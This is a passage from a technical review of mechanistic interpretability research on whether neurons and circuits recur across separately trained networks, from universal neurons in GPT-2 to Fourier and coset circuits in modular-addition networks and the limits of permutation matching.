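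Universal neurons also have unusually large weights, are inactive on most tokens and occasionally respond very strongly, as one would expect of neurons that detect something specific. The pre-activation values of other neurons, by contrast, roughly follow a bell curve.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed the five small models through training, using the same threshold and 5 million tokens. On average, 4.7% of neurons were universal after 100,000 steps, 5.6% after 200,000 and 5.7% after 300,000. These shares are a little higher than the earlier 4.2%, perhaps because Nandan and colleagues tested each pair of models separately instead of averaging over four. Changing the threshold makes a larger difference, since at 300,000 steps 11.3% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4 and only 2.4% passed 0.6.

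More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers, while the middle layers were less stable. Most of the universal neurons had already appeared by the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training. Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early, but we can't tell from the study when or how quickly that happened.

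### Rosetta neurons and model size

All these comparisons involve networks that differ only in seed. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared models from different families, which also differ in architecture and training data. They call two neurons Rosetta neurons if each is the other's nearest neighbour by correlation across all layers.

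The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Each comparison used about 10 million tokens of text. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the researchers compared activations on stretches of text between token boundaries that both models shared. They also compared image generators with image classifiers and similar vision models of up to 5 billion parameters.

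Larger models had more Rosetta neurons, but they made up a smaller share of the total. The count grew as N^α, where N is the number of neurons and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share would fall by 60%.

Two null tests support the claim that these matches come from learning. Untrained networks produced very few matches, and the number didn't rise steadily with network size. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the positions in one model's activations, the count fell to between roughly 20 and 100, again with no steady increase. That is far below the n/2 expected if the scores were independent, perhaps because a few neurons were the nearest neighbours of many others. Allowing each neuron several nearest neighbours instead of one gave more matches but a similar exponent.

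The null comparisons show that chance can't explain most of the matches, but matched neurons aren't necessarily similar. The matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can be each other's best match and still respond quite differently. The Rosetta count therefore isn't directly comparable to the count of universal neurons.

Dravid and colleagues propose an explanation for the slow growth. Suppose a network learns many features, ranked by importance, and the importance of feature r is proportional to r^(−β) with β > 1. Let s_r be the signal-to-noise ratio of feature r in the neuron that represents it most cleanly. The network has a limited budget for representing features cleanly, so it maximizes

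Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant. At the best allocation, a little more of the budget must be worth the same for every feature that gets any. This makes r^(−β)/(1 + s_r) constant, which gives

s_r = (r0/r)^β − 1

for features up to some cutoff r0, and zero beyond it. Adding these up shows that the total budget used grows in proportion to r0^β, so r0 grows as N^(1/β). If neurons recur across models when they represent one feature cleanly enough, their number grows at the same rate. The measured exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2.

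The formula also predicts that the most important features get cleaner as the network grows, while the rest stay mixed together. Some measurements support this. In larger Pythia models, the output weights of Rosetta neurons were more concentrated on small sets of tokens, while those of other neurons remained unselective. For a family of image classifiers, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the images that most activated each neuron and asked whether they shared a single visual feature. As model size increased, GPT-5.4 answered yes for a larger share of Rosetta neurons and a smaller share of the others.

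In larger models, Rosetta neurons also responded more to code and mathematics, even though all the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture of text. In one demonstration, the researchers used a single Rosetta neuron to select JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages. The neuron found nearly all the JavaScript, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98. A non-Rosetta neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 from random selection. However, the demonstration compared only these two neurons.

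### Superposition and autoencoder features

This explanation depends on superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons. The features are directions in activation space that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to each other. Interference between them stays small if only a few are active at once. Under superposition, individual neurons become polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

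For example, we can fit three features into two neurons by placing their directions 120 degrees apart. If exactly one feature is active at a time, reading along that feature's direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −½, which a relu turns into zero. The network can therefore recover all three features, although neither neuron corresponds to just one of them.

Suppose a second network uses the same three directions rotated by 45 degrees. If the features are equally common, no neuron in one network correlates above 0.71 with any neuron in the other, even though every feature has an exact counterpart. Matching the networks neuron by neuron would understate how much they have in common.

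Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other possible causes, including features at right angles to each other that don't line up with the neurons. In that case there are no more features than neurons, and rotating the activations would separate the features.

A sparse autoencoder tries to find the features without assuming that they line up with neurons. It approximates an activation vector x as

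x ≈ b + f1 d1 + f2 d2 + … + fK dK,

where the directions d are the same for all inputs and most of the strengths f are zero for any given input. K is usually larger than the number of coordinates in x. Training lowers the approximation error while keeping the strengths sparse. To compare two networks, researchers can correlate the strengths of their features, just as they would correlate neurons.

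If autoencoder features are closer than neurons to what networks learn, they should recur more reliably across networks. The evidence is mixed. Nandan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Michael Lan and others that found significant alignment between autoencoder features from different language models. But *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a survey by a non-specialist blogger, notes that different teams mapping the features of the same model reported different results.

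That disagreement matters for any comparison across seeds because each autoencoder has its own training seed. A feature that appears in network A's autoencoder but not in B's could reflect a difference between the networks or just between the autoencoders. One way to tell is to train two autoencoders on A alone and count how many features recur. If only half do, then finding half of A's features in B's autoencoder is no evidence that the networks differ. Comparing neurons avoids this problem because they are part of the network and don't have to be learned by a separate model.

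### The case for neurons

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that in AlexNet, an image classifier from the early 2010s, explanations using single neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those using principal components (the directions in which activations vary most). Li and colleagues based their networks on AlexNet's design, and the result fits their finding that subspaces recur more reliably than the units within them.

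Recent work on language models gives more support for using neurons as the units of a circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-authored *Zoom In*, which presented some of that evidence. In one example, a car detector seemed to spread its signal across a set of dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

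The essay attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it responded to an arbitrary mixture of things.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image classifier studied in *Zoom In*, with architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the improved version 99 to 100% were. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two.)

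In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now puts the figure at about 70%, based on a random sample of 500. Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI ...* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

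A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more measurable evidence from a mixture-of-experts Qwen model. Setting the weakest 92% of the experts' neuron activations to zero for each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

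inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share of neurons a model needed for each token fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so a full account of what it does on any one token would be much longer.

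Even if most neurons in a network are easy to interpret, they may not recur in another network. Cammarata found that when a network has more capacity, a general car neuron divides into several neurons for particular kinds of car. Two networks could make this division differently, one by type of car and the other by angle of view. All their car neurons would then be easy to interpret, but few would have a close match in the other network. This may help explain how about 70% of neurons in one GPT-2 model can have a single main meaning while only 1 to 5% of neurons in smaller GPT-2 models are universal.

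Correlation may also miss some real agreement. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is among roughly the highest or lowest 3% of its activations. If a neuron's activations follow a bell curve, those extremes account for only about a third of the variance, so the correlation would depend mostly on weaker activations, which hardly affect the output. Comparing neurons only on the inputs that activate them strongly might give a different count.

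### Neurons that fire together but act differently

Correlation measures whether two neurons respond to the same inputs, but not how they affect later computation. Two neurons that respond identically to dates would have a correlation of 1 even if their outgoing weights differed so that one raised the probability of a year and the other lowered it.

Neurons can also promote the same output while responding to different inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that helps the model produce the name John, both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases. If another model used separate neurons for computing and for religion, neither might correlate strongly with this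 one, though all three would promote the same word.

Shone and Dunlap, who did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, argue that looking at outputs removes much of the case against neurons. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A one-to-one matching could therefore pair every neuron involved in a fact without showing how those neurons work together.

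If two language models share a vocabulary, we can compare their neurons by which tokens they promote or suppress. Multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights by its model's output matrix gives a score for each token, and these scores are comparable across the models even if their residual streams use different coordinates. This works best for neurons in the last layers, which affect the prediction most directly. Earlier neurons may matter mainly through their effect on later ones.

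Interventions are a more direct test of what neurons do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons' outgoing weights to steer models' behaviour, and this worked about as well as methods that require training. Nandan and colleagues set the outputs of universal neurons in their GPT-2 models to zero. This changed the models' predictions substantially, most of all when the neurons were in the first layer. Doing the same to non-universal neurons made little difference.

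That last result is hard to interpret. Nandan and colleagues say they removed all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the total, and it would be remarkable if that barely affected the model. They don't say whether the two groups they compared were the same size. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons also tend to have larger weights, so removing one usually takes more out of the residual stream. A fairer control would remove the same number of non-universal neurons from the same layers, with similar weights and activations. Even then, the experiment would show only that universal neurons matter within each model, because it doesn't test whether a neuron and its counterpart in another model have the same effect.

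## What networks trained on modular addition share and where they differ

Small networks trained on modular addition are much better understood than language models, so researchers can more easily check whether two of them work the same way. The sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p, so with p = 113, 100 + 50 gives 37. The network receives a and b as arbitrary symbols and has to learn from examples how the numbers relate. It outputs a logit for each answer c from 0 to p − 1. There are only p² questions, or 12,769 for p = 113, so researchers can test a trained network on all of them.

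### The Fourier circuit

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer solves this task for p = 113. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Take a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The computation has three steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
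2. The attention heads and the hidden layer combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output weights hold cos(wc) and sin(wc) for every possible answer c, and give it the score
cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) = cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of p, which is exactly when c is the right answer. The network doesn't have to divide by p, because the wave repeats every p steps.

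A single frequency could in principle identify the right answer, but only by a tiny margin. For p = 113, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies, whose peaks coincide only at the right answer. With equal weight on the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

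### Evidence from one transformer

The transformer had four attention heads and 512 hidden units, and trained on 30% of the pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it grokked, meaning that its test accuracy jumped long after it had fitted its training data. Nanda and colleagues found that the Fourier circuit had formed gradually between roughly passes 1,400 and 9,400. Test accuracy jumped only when weight decay removed the memorized answers.

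A Fourier transform of the embedding measures how much of each wave it contains. Only six frequencies had a noticeable size, and later parts of the network made significant use of five, called the key frequencies. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explains 95% of the variance in the logits. Most hidden units also specialize in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, waves of a single frequency and their products explain more than 85% of the variance in the unit's activation.

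Ablations gave stronger evidence. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the hidden activations that the output weights use, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

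The formula is still an idealization. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, fed the same transformer artificial inputs that varied continuously rather than in whole-number steps. An exact multiplication of the waves would turn a small circle of inputs into a small circle of outputs. The trained network typically turned it into an ellipse 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as it was wide. Two networks could therefore follow the same formula on whole numbers but behave differently between them.

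### Why the frequencies depend on the seed

Training with a different seed generally gives different key frequencies. Fuentes and colleagues, for instance, compared six training runs and identified the five strongest frequencies separately in each.

A symmetry of the task explains why. Suppose p is prime, and we rename every number a as ua mod p, where u is fixed and not a multiple of p. The addition table stays correct, because ua + ub = u(a + b). But renaming changes the frequency of every wave, and the right choice of u turns any frequency into any other. The embeddings start out random, so nothing distinguishes one number from another before training. If the training pairs are also chosen at random, no frequency is more likely than another.

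Frequencies k and p − k give the same cosine, so p = 113 has 56 distinct frequencies and about 3.8 million ways to choose five. Two random sets of five would share fewer than one frequency on average. The symmetry is weaker when the modulus isn't prime, because some frequencies then divide it and others don't. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that networks trained on addition modulo 66 were more likely to learn frequencies that divide 66.

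### Phases in two-layer networks

Networks without attention show more clearly how the hidden units work together. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 relu units in one hidden layer on all pairs for p = 23. Each hidden unit adds the weight it has for the first number to the weight it has for the second, applies the relu and passes the result to the output. After training, a unit's weights followed two waves of the same frequency almost exactly:

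input weight for the number x: α cos(ωx + φ)
output weight for the answer j: β cos(ωj + ψ)

Here ω = 2πk/p, where k is the unit's frequency, and the phases φ and ψ set where the waves peak. The output phase was always twice the input phase, ψ = 2φ. Among units with the same frequency, the phases were spread evenly around the circle. The sizes α and β were similar across all units.

The doubling is easiest to understand if we replace the relu with a square. The two input weights add up to

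2α cos(ω(x−y)/2) cos(ω(x+y)/2 + φ).

Squaring this doubles the angle in the second cosine, giving a wave in x + y with phase 2φ. Multiplying by an output wave with the same phase makes the phases cancel, and the unit's contribution to answer j is proportional to

cos²(ω(x−y)/2) · [cos(ω(x+y−j)) + 2cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x+y+j) + 4φ)].

The first term in the brackets is the score from the Fourier circuit. The other two are errors that depend on the unit's phase, and they cancel in a sum over units with evenly spread phases. Three units with phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees are enough. He et al. call this majority voting.

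One flaw remains, because the factor in front of the brackets depends on x − y. He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies are equally represented, the network's logits peak at x + y, with peaks half as high at 2x and 2y. For 3 + 5, the correct answer, 8, gets the highest logit, but 6 and 10 also score well above the rest.

He and colleagues tested whether squares can be used to explain a relu network by replacing the relu in the trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the square or the absolute value, and fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with x or x³. The network therefore depends on the part of the function that treats positive and negative inputs alike. Since relu(x) = ½(x + |x|), that part of the relu is ½|x|.

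A unit's random starting weights contain some of every frequency, and training makes one of them dominate. With small starting weights and the square function, the frequencies in a unit grow separately, and the one that dominates tends to start large and with ψ already close to 2φ. He et al. compare this to a lottery. The seed sets each unit's starting weights separately, so units at the same position in two networks will usually have different frequencies.

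### All frequencies or only a few

The 512 units in this network covered all 11 frequencies available for p = 23, whereas the transformer used 5 of the 56 available to it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* attributes the difference to architecture. A network with one hidden layer that receives each number directly, as a list of zeros with a single 1, learns all the frequencies, while a network with a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer learns only a few. One-layer transformers have a trainable embedding, which explains why they had seemed to behave differently from plain networks.

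Width matters too, since a network can't cover more frequencies than it has units. If every unit drew one of 11 frequencies at random, a layer of 20 units would miss one or two on average, while a layer of 512 would almost never miss any.

A few frequencies can be enough because each new one separates the right answer further from the wrong ones. Suppose a network gives equal weight to m randomly chosen frequencies, so that the right answer scores m. The same paper proves that the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

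m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For p = 113, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a margin above a tenth of the maximum score. The required number grows only logarithmically with p, as did the number that trained networks learned over a wide range of moduli. The theorem doesn't explain why an embedding or an extra layer makes a network learn only a few frequencies, and the paper leaves that question open.

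### Other groups and the coset reply

If separately trained networks use different frequencies, it isn't obvious whether their circuits should count as the same. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) addresses this by studying a larger family of tasks, in which networks learn to combine two elements of a group. A group is a set whose elements can be combined and undone, such as the integers modulo p under addition. Another example is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two means carrying out one after the other.

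A representation ρ of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. Irreducible representations are the ones that can't be split into smaller ones. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them in the hidden layer, and give each answer c the score

trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹),

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations by 2πka/p and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p). The Fourier circuit is therefore a special case, and each frequency corresponds to one irreducible representation.

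In a network trained on reorderings of five objects, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Other networks used different representations, and the number of representations and the order in which they appeared varied with the seed and the training settings. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. They rejected strong universality, in which networks share the same features and circuits.

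In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the setup but reached a different conclusion about the mechanism. They found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, apart from the simple case of tracking whether a reordering is even or odd. Instead, the units sort reorderings into cosets. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, which is a smaller group inside the full one. For example, the reorderings that move object 1 to position 5 form a coset of the subgroup that leaves object 1 where it is.

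Suppose we apply a reordering τ and then another, σ. The result moves object 1 to position 5 exactly when τ moves object 1 to the position whose contents σ moves to 5. A unit can check this by assigning the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions. It takes the value of the position whose contents σ moves to 5 and subtracts the value of the position where τ moves object 1. The total is zero exactly when the two positions are the same. The relu outputs zero for negative totals, so a second unit with all signs reversed is needed to detect them. A positive output from either unit rules out every answer that moves object 1 to position 5, and similar pairs for other objects and positions rule out the remaining wrong answers.

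Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. Over 99% of the hidden units responded at least partly according to the cosets of some subgroup, and most gave almost exactly the same value throughout each coset. Removing the units that didn't fit the pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks. They also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which should help if each unit tests whether a total is zero. Average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, a drop that the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

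Much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts, because the number of cosets that two reorderings share is correlated with the trace score. A network that counts cosets will therefore look as though it computes traces. The accounts still describe different circuits, since there are many more subgroups than irreducible representations. In some cases, units that sorted reorderings by the same subgroup had different representations in different training runs. The coset account is better supported for these networks because Stander and colleagues tested predictions that distinguish it from the other account.

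More recent theory supports part of the representation picture. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), a follow-up to their work on modular addition, He, Wang and colleagues prove that for any finite group, each unit almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. The proof assumes a square activation function and training on all pairs. Each unit keeps only a rank-one part of the representation, a matrix formed by multiplying one column by one row. The theorem therefore doesn't show that relu networks multiply whole matrices.

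### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, challenged universality in a different way, arguing that transformers can learn two different circuits for modular addition, depending on their attention. It found the Clock, which is the Fourier circuit of Nanda and colleagues, in transformers with ordinary learned attention, and the Pizza in transformers whose attention was fixed so that every token counts equally.

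Both circuits place a and b on a circle, but they combine them differently. The Clock goes straight to the summed angle, which requires multiplying the waves. The Pizza just adds the two points as vectors:

(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = 2cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The result points along the halfway angle, and its length depends on the difference between a and b. If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the length is close to zero and that frequency says almost nothing about the answer, so other frequencies have to make up for it. The score for an answer c becomes

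|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

To tell the circuits apart, Zhong and colleagues measured distance irrelevance, which is the variation in the correct answer's logit among input pairs with the same a − b, divided by its variation across all pairs. It was 0.85 for a Clock network and 0.17 for a Pizza network.

Two papers from 2025 argue that the distinction disappears on closer inspection. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a number below 91 (7 × 13) leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder defines a coset, and only 10 is in both. A prime modulus has no such divisors, but a wave still defines an approximate coset, a set of numbers on which it has similar values. For p = 113, frequency 14 barely separates 0 from 8 or 105, and frequency 35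 barely separates 0 from 42 or 71. Together, the two frequencies distinguish 0 from all four. The paper argues that plain networks, Clocks and Pizzas all work this way, and connects the result to the coset circuits of Stander and colleagues.

To test this, the researchers replaced units with simple formulas and checked whether the networks still got the right answers. In plain networks, sums of a wave in a and a wave in b were enough in every layer. In transformers, these sums fitted the first layer well, but later layers also needed waves in a + b. The claim that the networks share one algorithm is quite abstract, since it fits any network that combines several waves to single out an answer. It would be false if the units weren't periodic, but in these experiments the units were nearly always periodic.

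*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) takes all the first-layer units with the same frequency and treats their inputs to the relu as the coordinates of a point, with one point for each pair (a, b). The paper proves that if each unit has the same phase for a and b, the points fill a flat disc, which is the Pizza's vector sum. If the phases are independent, the points form a torus, the surface of a ring, in four dimensions. The disc is a flattened version of this torus. The Clock's circle can't arise in this layer under either condition.

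They then trained hundreds of networks with p = 59 and looked at where each unit was most active. In both kinds of transformer, the peaks clustered near a = b, as expected if the phases are equal, and the two distributions were almost the same. Zhong and colleagues' published Clock network also had the disc, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variance. Plain networks that take the two embeddings side by side, with separate weights for each, formed the torus.

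That difference helps explain the formula of He and colleagues. Their network uses the same weights for both numbers, so the phases must be equal, and its scores depend on x − y, as they do in the Pizza algorithm.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) studied networks with separate weights for the two numbers and found the opposite. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 for every seed and training method. These networks are Clocks by the 2023 test, but that test uses only the logits. A torus in the first layer would also produce logits that hardly depend on a − b, so the measurement doesn't contradict Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues.

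The sides in this dispute are mostly making claims about different levels of description:

| Work | What networks share | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Chughtai and colleagues | An algorithm based on representations | Which representations, how many and in what order |
| Stander and colleagues | Coset circuits, for reordering tasks | Which subgroups the units respond to |
| Zhong and colleagues | Numbers placed on circles | The circuit that combines them |
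| *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* | A template for narrowing down the answer | Frequencies, phases and how each layer carries out the template |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | The shape formed by all units of one frequency, up to flattening | Frequencies, individual units and whether the shape is a torus or a disc |

The 2025 papers answer the objection that the networks learn different algorithms, but none of them claims that networks with different seeds share the same frequencies, let alone the same units. They do not rebut Chughtai and colleagues' case against strong universality.

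### How closely two seeds agree

Sager and colleagues measured how much networks agree when they have the same training pairs and differ only in their starting weights. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and learned addition modulo 31 from 60% of the pairs. For each network, they collected the logits for every possible answer to every question, 31³ = 29,791 numbers in all. The correlation between the logits of two networks was 0.446.

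Networks with over 99% test accuracy can have a logit correlation this low because accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, while the correlation also depends on the scores of all the wrong answers. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated across the full table of questions and answers, so two perfect networks for p = 113 with five key frequencies each, none in common, would have a logit correlation of zero. If the frequencies all had equal weight, the correlation would equal the fraction of frequencies the networks shared.

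Networks trained with p = 31 have less room to differ because there are only 15 frequencies. Sager and colleagues found that a network needed about seven of them to recover 95% of its accuracy. Two random sets of seven would share 3.3 frequencies on average, which would give a correlation of 0.47. This is close to the measured value, but real logits contain more than waves at these frequencies.

Cosines of a + b − c explained only 57% of the variance in the logits, compared with 95% in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. The fitted cosines alone still gave the right answer for every test pair. The unexplained part of the logits had a correlation of just 0.235 between seeds, so Sager and colleagues see little evidence of a second shared computation. These figures imply that the fitted cosines have a correlation of about 0.6 between seeds and account for roughly three-quarters of the total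 agreement. Some of the remaining agreement could come from the shared training pairs.

The training method made surprisingly little difference to the logits. Sager and colleagues changed it by rescaling the gradients so that every unit in the first hidden layer received an equally large learning signal. To measure how many units a network used, they took the sizes a1, a2, … of the units' outgoing weights and computed

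(a1 + a2 + …)² / (a1² + a2² + …),

which equals the number of units if all the sizes are the same. This effective count rose from about 154 to 254 of the 256 units, while test accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Logits from networks trained with different methods had correlations of 0.427 to 0.467, about the same as between two seeds of the ordinary method. Two circuits can therefore differ greatly in size and still agree as well as two ordinary training runs do.

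Sager and colleagues also compared the first hidden layers directly, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two networks' patterns of similarity between inputs match. A perfect match scores 1. The average was 0.57 between networks trained the ordinary way from different seeds, and 0.74 between those trained with equalized gradients. Reordering or rotating a layer's units doesn't change its CKA, so these networks differ by more than the order of their units, which limits how well any matching of units could work.

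## When permutation can align modular-addition networks

The weights of these networks follow waves, so we can calculate what a permutation can and can't do. In the plain network of He and colleagues, a hidden unit has input weights α cos(ωx + φ) and output weights β cos(ωj + 2φ). Two such units can differ in frequency, phase and size.

### When two units overlap

Suppose a unit in network A has frequency k and phase φ, and a unit in network B has frequency k' and phase φ'. Weight matching scores the pair by the inner product of their weights. Leaving out the sizes, the input weights contribute

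Σ cos(ωx + φ) cos(ω'x + φ'),

summed over all p residues, the numbers x from 0 to p − 1. A product of two cosines is half the cosine of the difference plus half the cosine of the sum:

½ cos((ω − ω')x + φ − φ') + ½ cos((ω + ω')x + φ + φ').

Each of these waves completes a whole number of cycles over the p residues, so it sums to zero unless it is constant. Frequencies run from 1 to (p − 1)/2, so the second wave is never constant, and the first is constant only if k = k'. The overlap is therefore (p/2) cos(φ − φ') for units with the same frequency and zero otherwise.

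The output weights follow the same rule with doubled phases. If all the waves have size 1, two units with the same frequency and a phase gap of δ have a total score of

(p/2)(cos δ + cos 2δ).

The score is p for identical units, zero at a phase difference of 60 degrees, and negative between 60 and 180 degrees. Units with different frequencies always score zero. Weight matching will therefore choose a unit of the wrong frequency over one of the right frequency that is more than 60 degrees out of phase, and it cannot distinguish between units of the wrong frequency.

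Activation matching has much the same problem. With a square activation function, units with different frequencies have uncorrelated activations over all input pairs. With relu, the correlations can differ slightly from zero because relu adds waves at multiples of the original frequency.

### How often two networks share frequencies

For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies. Assume that two networks each use five, and that every set of five is equally likely. The probability that they have none in common is

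(51 · 50 · 49 · 48 · 47) / (56 · 55 · 54 · 53 · 52) ≈ 0.61.

The two networks share exactly one key frequency about 33% of the time, and two or more about 6% of the time. Smaller sets overlap even less often. Nanda and colleagues found only three or four key frequencies in each of the four other transformers they trained. Two networks with four each would have none in common 74% of the time.

The uniform choice is an assumption. When the training pairs are random, the symmetry of the task makes each frequency equally likely, which is enough to give an average of 25/56, or about 0.45, shared frequencies. But some combinations of five might be more likely than others because they separate the answers better. Two networks trained on the same pairs might also favour the same frequencies.

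The available measurements mostly fit the assumption. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained 15 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97. For each pair of networks, they divided the number of strongest frequencies the two shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.05, close to the value of about 0.06 expected for random sets of five frequencies out of 48. Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, trained 32 small transformers on addition modulo 59, and no two ended with nearly the same frequency spectrum.

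One small comparison points the other way. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that two plain networks shared the dominant frequencies 6 and 21, while a transformer used neither. An overlap of two would be unusual if frequencies were chosen uniformly at random, but not unusual enough for a single pair of networks to be strong evidence.

### Relabelling changes frequencies, reordering doesn't

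Renaming the numbers, which changes a network's frequencies, gives a simple way to build two equally good networks that no permutation can match. Take a trained network A and define B by

B's logit for answer j, given x and y = A's logit for answer 2j, given 2x and 2y,

with all the doubling done modulo p. Doubling preserves the addition table, so B has exactly the same accuracy and loss as A over the full table.

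B's weight for the number x is A's weight for 2x, so a wave of frequency k in A has frequency 2k in B, or p − 2k if 2k is more than half of p. Doubling the key frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' main transformer (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) gives 28, 43, 31, 29 and 9, none of which are in the original set. Any nonzero multiplier u works the same way.

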